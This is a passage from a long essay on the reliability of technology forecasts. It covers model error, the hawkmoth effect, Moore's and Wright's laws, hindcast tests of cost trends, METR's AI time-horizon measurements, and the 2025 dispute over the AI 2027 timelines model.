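Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, are more pessimistic about the calculation. They use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model is perfect and the frequencies in its simulations are real probabilities. In the actual world, forecasters meet "Big Surprises", important events that the model can't represent, such as a ceiling on energy per kilogram in the battery example. Thompson and Smith argue that a Big Surprise invalidates the model's probabilities instead of just updating them.

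How well forecasters can estimate the chance that their model is wrong depends on the task. In weather-like tasks, outcomes arrive quickly and often, so meteorologists, for example, can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and learn how many days ahead their model is useful. In climate-like tasks, the outcome arrives too late to help with the decision, so forecasters have to rely on how well the model reproduces the past and on expert judgement of its defects.

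Thompson and Smith's example of such a judgement comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climate models gave a 90% probability that the global temperature in 2100 would fall within a certain range. IPCC experts, some of whom had worked on those models, judged that the probability was only about two-thirds, which raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%. Ord and colleagues recommend the same kind of allowance. Thompson and Smith add that keeping the 90% figure would also have been an expert judgement, that the structure of the models was perfect.

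Forecasting the arrival of AGI is a climate-like task, while forecasting next quarter's time horizon is closer to a weather-like one, because the result can soon be checked. A good record on short-term forecasts gives some support to a model's longer ones, but it can't show that the same equations will hold when AI does most of the research.

Thompson and Smith also want users to ask whether a model is adequate for their purpose, not only whether it is the best available. They worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian charities that decides within 72 hours of an alert whether to release money. Forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which left enough time to act. Thompson and Smith expect forecasts of some other hazards to be so uninformative that the charities would do better to ignore them. By the same test, a model of AI timelines might be good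 enough to help a government decide whether to prepare this decade, but too crude for choosing between 2028 and 2030.

### The hawkmoth effect

Thompson and Smith also give a mathematical reason to distrust models that are nearly right. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting state can grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. This is the butterfly effect, and forecasters deal with it by running a model from many slightly different starting points and treating the spread of results as probabilities. The hawkmoth effect is a similar sensitivity to small differences in the equations, and running the model from more starting points doesn't correct for it.

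Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate it with an invented fish pond. The number of fish, r, is a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. An apprentice predicts each week's fraction from the last one:

next week's r = 4r(1 − r)

The true equation is slightly different from the apprentice's, but their results never differ by more than 0.005 over a single week. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both equations. The resulting probability distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly at all by week eight. By then, the apprentice gave high probabilities to things that didn't happen and low probabilities to things that did.

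Combining several models may not solve the problem. Thompson and Smith argue that a starting state varies in a limited number of quantities, while the possible equations are endless, so the spread of a handful of models need not match the spread of the true possibilities. In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer reply that Frigg and colleagues underrate statisticians' tools for handling model uncertainty, though they concede that these tools have serious limits in climate science.

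The larger dispute is about how common the effect is. The argument that it is common relies on a theorem that Stephen Smale proved in the 1960s. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations never alter the overall pattern of its behaviour. Smale showed that some systems are not structurally stable, and neither are any of the systems close to them. Thompson and Smith infer that a slightly wrong model almost always has the wrong pattern, and that its probability forecasts will be "wildly wrong". Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, argues that the theorem shows only that forecasters can't take stability for granted. It doesn't show that most systems are unstable in the ordinary sense of "most", and it leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models.

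The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued, with various co-authors, that the hawkmoth effect is not generally important. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that errors in a model's structure sometimes seem to ruin forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does, and asks how often this happens. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016) treats the step from the pond to real models as an argument by analogy and looks for differences that weaken it. Structural stability is also an awkward test of a forecast because it concerns patterns, not the size of errors. Two systems with different long-run patterns may give similar numbers for as long as anyone needs them. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that Winsberg's criticisms fail. Lam observes that both sides agree that structural error can be a real worry in certain cases. That favours examining each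 model separately, since neither the pond nor the theorem shows how a particular model will behave.

Many technology models are much less sensitive to small errors than the pond model. If a model assumes that some ability doubles every year, and real growth is 1% a year slower, the level it predicts for ten years from now arrives less than two months late. Feedback loops make a model more sensitive, because slower research also delays the AI that would have sped it up. Even so, a large omission, such as the ceiling on battery energy, is probably a greater danger to most technology forecasts than a tiny error that grows.

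### How forecasters adjust for unknown errors

The AI Futures Project publishes both its model's output and each author's all-things-considered forecast, which is the author's final probability after adjusting for what the model omits. In 2025 its model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than AC. Eli Lifland's median was 2030 because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was mistaken or left out important factors, and some to other methods, which mostly gave later dates. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that he was glad he had adjusted, because 2030 by then looked more accurate. His forecast for AC was again later than the model's, but he adjusted less because the new model had been tested much more.

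Brendan Halstead adjusted the probability of AC by January 2030 down from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He didn't derive these figures from a formula, but in the formula they are consistent with a 20% chance that the model is unsound and, if it is, a 20% chance of AC by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. They are equally consistent with a 25% chance that the model is unsound and, if it is, chances of 30% and 50%. Publishing the chance that the model is unsound separately from the chances of AC in that case would let readers see which they disagree with.

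Daniel Kokotajlo adjusted in the other direction. He became slightly more confident than the model because three ways of estimating the effective compute needed for AC had given him about the same date. Agreement between methods reduces the chance of error if the methods fail independently. But all three supplied an input to the same larger model, so if its equations are wrong, all three dates are wrong. Kokotajlo had also chosen the parameters for all three. He chose them without calculating the results first, but he and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

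A forecaster may also move one milestone later than the model's date and another earlier. In January 2026 Lifland put AC about a year and a half later than the model did, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model overestimated the time between the two milestones because it left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. In August, for much the same reason, Halstead capped that time at ten, five or two years in three-quarters of his simulations. He also imposed a minimum of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

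### Do unknown errors mean later dates?

Lifland and Halstead assume that unknown errors should move the median for AC later. This assumption has some support. Modellers start from the forces that drive progress and may easily overlook an obstacle. In August, Lifland and colleagues corrected two mistakes that had made AI progress look too fast. They had ignored the time needed to train new systems before better algorithms take effect, and they had calibrated the model as if AI were not yet speeding up research.

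Another reason is that uncertainty has more room to spread towards late dates than early ones, since an event that hasn't happened can't arrive before today but can arrive centuries from now. According to a reply in the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, growth in computing power and human labour also slows in the model's later years, which stretches the distribution's late tail further.

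But modellers can leave out accelerators, such as AI's effects on hardware research, as well as obstacles. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders left out whole routes to AGI. Events have also moved the group's dates earlier, against the direction of the previous adjustments. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November Lifland and colleagues expected even SAR in 2027.

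A forecaster can think that most errors mean delay and still raise the probability of an early date. Suppose the model's 30% chance of failing in the example above consists of a 20% chance that it has missed an obstacle and a 10% chance that it has missed an accelerator. If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 2% in the first case and 56% in the second, the two cases contribute 0.4 and 5.6 percentage points, the same six-point total as before. Two-thirds of the probability of failure is on the side of delay, yet allowing for failure nearly doubles the chance that AGI arrives by 2030. The forecaster could consistently move the median later as well, but shifting the whole distribution towards later dates would wrongly lower the chance of an early arrival.

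Doubt about a model is a poor reason to assume that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describes a more general version of this mistake in his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The safe uncertainty fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. Alexander complains that people reasoned about AI timelines this way for years, although an event whose date nobody knows may happen soon.

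Alexander was mainly responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of radical technologies such as printing, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied with the example of an alien starship approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Past events don't supply an obvious starting probability either. A hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100%.

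Cowen made a better point when he warned that disaster is easier to describe than the many ways a society adapts, so people who keep arguing about the future may talk themselves into pessimism. The same bias could affect a forecaster's estimate for the case in which a model fails, if the forecaster fills in that case with whatever is easiest to imagine. Forecasters therefore have a reason to check that estimate, but not to set it at zero.

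Alexander's rule for complete ignorance doesn't supply the missing number either. He would give 50% to a statement you know nothing about. Applied to dates, this would mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and also a 50% chance by 2040, which leaves no chance that it arrives between those dates.

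## How far ahead a technology trend can be extended

We can judge how badly a model might fail by looking at how similar models have done. Few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates, but solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals have decades of recorded prices. Researchers have used these records to measure how fast errors grow as trend forecasts extend further into the future.

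### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, ties cost to experience instead. Each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, cuts the cost by a constant percentage. With c for the cost of one unit, t for time, x for cumulative production, and a, b, m and w for constants that the forecaster estimates from past data:

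Moore's law: c = a × e^(−mt)

Wright's law: c = b × x^(−w)

If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Wright's law implies that cost falls exponentially at the rate wg. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that this is Moore's law with m = wg. As long as production grows steadily, the two laws give the same forecast, and past prices can't show which is right.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing at its usual pace. Suppose a battery costs $100, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, and cumulative production has doubled every two years. If that growth continues, ten more years bring five more doublings, and both laws forecast a cost of $33. But if annual production stays at last year's level, ten years bring slightly less than two doublings. Wright's law then forecasts about $64, while Moore's law still forecasts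 $33.

If cost depends on experience rather than time, a forecast that extends a cost trend by the calendar applies only while production grows steadily. That steady growth eventually ends for every successful product. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) describe the usual path as an S-curve, with a long phase of exponential growth that tapers off as the market fills up.

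### Which law forecasts better

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a model to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on current annual output did worse over short periods. Another, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that the researchers dropped it. This is a typical sign of overfitting, where a model with too many adjustable numbers matches chance variation in the data.

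The near tie is weak evidence about how the two laws compare, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the laws give similar predictions when it does. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Nagy and colleagues also forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels, using data up to 2009. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

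### How error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the errors widen and how fast. They treat cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, so a change of −0.10 is a fall of about 10%. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. A forecaster who instead fits a straight trend line assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so shocks accumulate.

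To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average of the last m yearly changes and apply it to the latest cost once for each of the τ years ahead. Their forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and their contribution to the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which contributes τ²/m. A further factor allows for having to estimate K from the same few years:

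expected squared error, in units of K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With ten yearly changes, the result for five years ahead is 9/7 × (5 + 25/10), or about 9.6. Its square root is 3.1, so the typical error is 3.1 times as large as a typical yearly shock. For twenty years ahead, the result is 9/7 × (20 + 400/10), or about 77, so the typical error is 8.8 times as large as a typical yearly shock.

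The price of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, with a K of about 0.15. A forecaster with only ten yearly changes like these would expect a $100 panel to cost about $61 in five years and $14 in twenty. One typical error in either direction gives a range of $38 to $97 at five years and $4 to $51 at twenty. The next table shows how the typical error depends on the length of the record, with the error given as the factor by which the actual cost is above or below the forecast.

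| Yearly changes in the record | Typical error 5 years ahead | Typical error 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Factor of 2.0 | Factor of 8.3 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.6 | Factor of 3.7 |
| 30 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2.5 |

Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the error when the forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the drift contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the length of the forecast. By this standard, a twenty-year forecast needs at least twenty years of data, but the trend in AI time horizons starts only in 2019.

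These errors can also be expressed in years. If costs fall 10% a year, a factor of 3.7 equals about thirteen years of progress, so a forecast that panels will cost $14 in twenty years could easily be off by a decade. Farmer and Lafond give an example in which solar panels start at three times the cost of a rival that gets no cheaper on average. The chance that solar is cheaper reaches one half after about eleven years, however erratic the rival's cost is. A more erratic cost only widens the range of possible dates around that median.

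### The test on 53 technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Yearly changes were correlated, with good years tending to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this correlation and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Estimating it from the price records alone gave only about 0.25, so some of the correction makes up for other things the model misses. With the correction, the typical errors in the ten-change example rise to factors of about 1.8 and 6.

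The corrected model, applied to 33 years of solar data, gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Longer records produced better forecasts in the tests, which supports using all the available data. More than eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than the model predicted, but few technologies had records long enough to show this.

Technologies that improved faster also had bigger shocks. On average, the typical shock, K, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement, so it was equal to roughly a year of progress for slow and fast technologies alike. A steep trend is therefore hardly better than a gentle one for predicting when something will happen.

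Some of the 53 trends broke during the period covered, and the measured errors include those breaks. This gives forecasters some evidence about structural error, which they would otherwise have to guess, but only for the kinds of break that these technologies went through.

### Forecasts that depend on production

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, similarly tested Wright's law on 51 products and technologies. They gave the model the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict, so their results show how well it forecasts cost when future production is known.

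The error in their model also depends on how fast future production grows compared with the past. If cumulative production has grown at a constant rate and then grows twice as fast, the part of the squared error that comes from the estimated slope quadruples. In the five-year example above, this would raise the typical error by about 40%. A government would want to use Wright's law for a crash programme, but the law is least reliable then because production would be growing much faster than before.

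A government considering a subsidy also needs to know whether extra production *causes* lower costs. Falling prices attract buyers, so production would rise as costs fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from experience. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence against a simple causal reading, including technologies that improved greatly before they were produced in large quantities. RethinkX's *Disruption and Moore's Law Part 1* describes a study of a case in which lower costs were not driving production and production did not grow exponentially. Cumulative production explained about half of the fall in cost, and other factors that changed with time explained the rest. If that result is typical, a subsidy can lower costs more than Moore's law implies but less than Wright's law implies.

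A close fit to past data doesn't show how far ahead a trend can be extended. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that each 1% increase in the cumulative payload sent to space came with a 0.34% fall in launch cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling. Since the turn of the century, this relationship has accounted for 95% of the variation in cost. But any two quantities that both change steadily will fit each other well, whether or not one affects the other. Lafond and colleagues found signs of this problem in about half of their cases when they compared levels of cost and production, which is one reason they used yearly changes instead.

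### Models compared with experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and the rest from models using Moore's or Wright's law. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to the climate research centre CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

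Both methods were too pessimistic. Their median forecasts were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is a structural change across the whole energy sector, as policies and social and market forces pushed many clean technologies forward together. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found slight over-optimism at long horizons. The results are compatible because six related technologies over at most ten years provide far fewer than six independent tests. A model that has worked on dozens of unrelated products can still be wrong about a whole sector at once.

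The researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. Experts can forecast a technology that has no price record, and they may know of developments that aren't yet in the data. But their forecasts can change a lot within a few years. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 put the cost of wind power in 2050 at about half of what experts had predicted in 2015.

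Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its future price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each site needs custom work. The forecaster then looks up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83–100%. The method's developers made this check after the costs were known, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

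### The cost of replacing fossil fuels

Way and colleagues applied Wright's law, with its measured errors, to the whole energy system. They wrote three scenarios for how much solar power, wind power, batteries and hydrogen equipment the world will install, and simulated many possible cost paths for each. Their fast scenario, which phases out fossil fuels by around 2050, has roughly an 80% chance of costing less than continuing to use fossil fuels. The expected saving is about $5–15 trillion, not counting any climate benefits.

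That 80% is conditional on the world installing the equipment on schedule, and Way and colleagues say they don't predict whether it will. The scenarios also run to 2070, while the hindcasts that support the method reach only twenty years ahead. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on Wright's law, though, since Moore's law gave qualitatively similar results.

Their strongest evidence concerns the models that climate policy had relied on until then. Nine teams of modellers had produced 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, whereas the average projection implied a fall of 23%. The modellers did not present their projections as forecasts, but governments used them to judge what cutting emissions would cost. *Clean technology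 cost projections*, a dataset from 2025, notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Way and colleagues attribute much of the error to limits that the modellers had placed on how fast solar power could spread and how cheap it could get. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums. Adding limits without evidence made these forecasts far too pessimistic, whereas the forecast in the airliner example was too optimistic because it left out a ceiling on battery energy.

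Evidence supports some limits. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), separated the cost of coal power into its components. Fuel was about 40% of the total, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend for over a century. Farmer and Lafond infer that cheaper power stations can reduce the total cost only to a limited extent, because the fuel still has to be paid for.

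### Technologies that never got cheaper

All of these tests cover mostly technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. A forecaster can therefore use their results to judge how far to trust an established downward trend, but not to estimate how likely a new technology is to have one.

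The selection probably also makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved, but someone forecasting partway through that record wouldn't have known the answer. A technology that got cheaper for five years and then more expensive for ten could drop out of the test, along with its bad forecasts. Their results held up when they removed half of the 53 technologies at random, but this check can't correct for the 13 they had already left out.

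The records they started from were not a fair sample either. Researchers collected whatever data they could find, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of costs and production, which excludes products that failed early. About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals. Many of those price series come from a book published in 1972, so they stop around then and miss the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw materials for many of these chemicals much more expensive.

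Way and colleagues believe that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Carbon capture, for example, has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Nuclear power has become more expensive, even though its use grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind power did later. Anyone who had applied Wright's law to the first reactors, with a learning rate borrowed from aircraft, would have forecast steadily cheaper electricity. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were also too low, by a factor of about three, for several decades.

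*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) treats South Korea as a partial exception, because evidence from its reactors suggests that costs can fall as a country builds up its own experience. It therefore matters whose production a modeller counts. Atouife and Jenkins examined this question for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types are an older alkaline one and a newer one built around a membrane. A modeller can assume that makers of both types learn from all electrolysers ever built, that they learn only from their own type, or that Chinese and Western makers also learn separately.

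Atouife and Jenkins used the same learning rate, 20% per doubling, and the same future production under two assumptions about how electrolyser costs fall. The membrane type stays more expensive than Western alkaline machines throughout the forecast if all electrolysers share their experience, but it eventually becomes cheaper if each type learns separately, because a small starting base doubles more easily. Shared learning starts from about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline, so growth to 140 gigawatts is only two and a half doublings, which cut the cost by 43%. A type that started from one gigawatt of its own and reached 35 would double about five times, cutting its cost by 68%.

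## Different curves through the same data: the dispute over AI 2027

The two electrolyser forecasts share a learning rate but reach different prices because modellers must choose how to apply it. AI forecasters who start from METR's time horizons face a similar choice. They can agree on every measurement and still give dates decades apart if they fit different curves to the data. The choice of curve was central to a long argument in 2025 about the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, and newer measurements haven't settled it.

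### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by finding out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a program can mark, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the analysts fit a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a human, t:

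ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here α reflects the AI's ability, and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The 80% time horizon is always shorter, by a factor of about seven if β is 0.5. Individual tasks don't follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

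The seven-month doubling time comes from the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and found a faster recent trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old results for the earliest AIs) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
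| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The speed therefore depends on both the starting year and the tasks. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which lowered its estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised them for recent AIs.

Leading AIs have also been getting too capable for the tasks to measure well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the best AIs' time horizons were moving through in 2025. The enlarged collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.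 In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. AIs were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

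The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the leading AIs' 50% time horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any cut from 0 to 60%. These figures are mainly about software. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, noted that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI to read a computer screen.

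### Two curves from one starting point

Suppose an AI has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and the next doubling takes four and a half months. These are the central figures from the *AI 2027* model. On an exponential curve, every later doubling also takes four and a half months. A superexponential curve is any curve that grows faster than that. In the version the *AI 2027* authors used, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is then

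4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. After t months the time horizon is 15 × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6) minutes, which reaches infinity at month 45 and is meaningless after that.

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 2.4 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
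| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

According to METR, error bars on time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could use measurements from the first year to tell these two curves apart. After two years the curves differ by a factor of almost four, and after three years by a factor of about 150.

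### The model published with AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters for the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. They forecast when a company would first have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two variants, time-horizon-extension, extends METR's trend until the 80% time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland estimated the required horizon at ten years, and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast. The authors gave 45% of the weight to the shrinking doubling time, about as much to a constant one, and the remaining tenth to slower growth. In all three cases they assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even the runs they called exponential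 accelerated over time.

The authors preferred the other variant, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from the date when AI is forecast to match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds the authors' estimates of the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as the one between small programs and the large, tangled ones that companies use. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the first variant and December 2028 in the second.

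### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal worked through the code and published a long critique. The main complaint was that AI 2027 gave almost half the weight to one superexponential curve, out of infinitely many, for poor reasons. One reason was that companies had begun to release AIs sooner after training them. But this implies that real progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained and later AIs only one month after, companies finished them further apart than they released them.

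titotal then fitted two superexponential curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months. A further exercise used six curves, each with a plausible story behind it. Five of them put the superhuman coder somewhere between mid-2026 and 2035, depending partly on whether Lifland or Jurkovic was right about the time horizon it needs. On the sixth, progress levelled off and the superhuman coder never arrived.

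Another complaint was that the starting time horizon hardly matters on the authors' curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the AI can do today. An AI that started at 15 *nanoseconds* would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes and about one more month to pass every longer time horizon. When one reader put 15 nanoseconds into the simulation, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The authors had drawn most of their inputs at random from wide ranges, but they used 15 minutes and 10% in every run.

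The model also gave strange results when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have without AI, meaning that AI had slowed researchers down. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

Some of the write-up didn't match the code. The write-up presented a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which put human-level performance between early 2026 and early 2027. The code contained no such curve, and each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. When new AIs appeared, the authors shared a graph on social media as weak evidence for their forecast, but neither variant of the model had produced it. titotal withdrew one accusation, that the write-up had left out the hand-entered dates, because one of its tables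 listed them.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment, and the group replied at length in late 2025. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most serious mistake was in how the code interpolated AI's effect on research speed. Lifland had estimated that AI was multiplying research speed by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. The same correction removed the impossible result for 2022.

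Fixing this bug alone delayed the first variant's median by nine months. With further corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the authors themselves, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors maintained that their main conclusion had survived, and in a narrow sense it had, because they had argued only that 2027 was a serious possibility. But the corrections nearly doubled the time from the original forecast to its median, from 28 months to 55.

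They also admitted that the graph hadn't come from the model and contained a bug of its own, and clarified that the RE-Bench dates were judgements informed by the fitted curve. Lifland agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and his next version treated the 10% as uncertain.

They rejected the complaint about nanoseconds. In their view, how hard the next doubling is depends on what AI can already do, so someone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which shifts the whole curve later. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on two numbers that are hard to measure: today's doubling time and how much each doubling time shrinks from the last. With a 10% reduction per step, an error of one month in today's doubling time moves the date when the time horizon becomes infinite by ten months. If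 the reduction is 5% instead, that date is 90 months away rather than 45.

### Why the time horizon might become infinite

The authors continued to defend the curve itself and came to think that 45% had been too little weight for superexponential growth. Their main argument is that, because METR measures tasks by how long they take people, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a company can build such an AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

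Even a very capable AI might not have an infinite time horizon. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a human. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the time horizon stays finite, as the April write-up had acknowledged. The forecasters answered that an AI vastly better than people would probably succeed at 80% or more of tasks at every length people can manage. That may be right, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and bend upwards only near the end.

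In arguing for an earlier bend, Lifland claimed that very long projects mostly test planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one project to another. Going from a 1,000-year task to a 2,000-year one should therefore take less new ability than going from one minute to two, which depends more on specialised knowledge. titotal suspected the reverse for present AIs, because they learn from examples, and examples of short tasks are far more plentiful.

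From his own experience of coding, Lifland expected the acceleration to become substantial at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the forecast's curve rises too fast at short time horizons compared with long ones. He kept the curve because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

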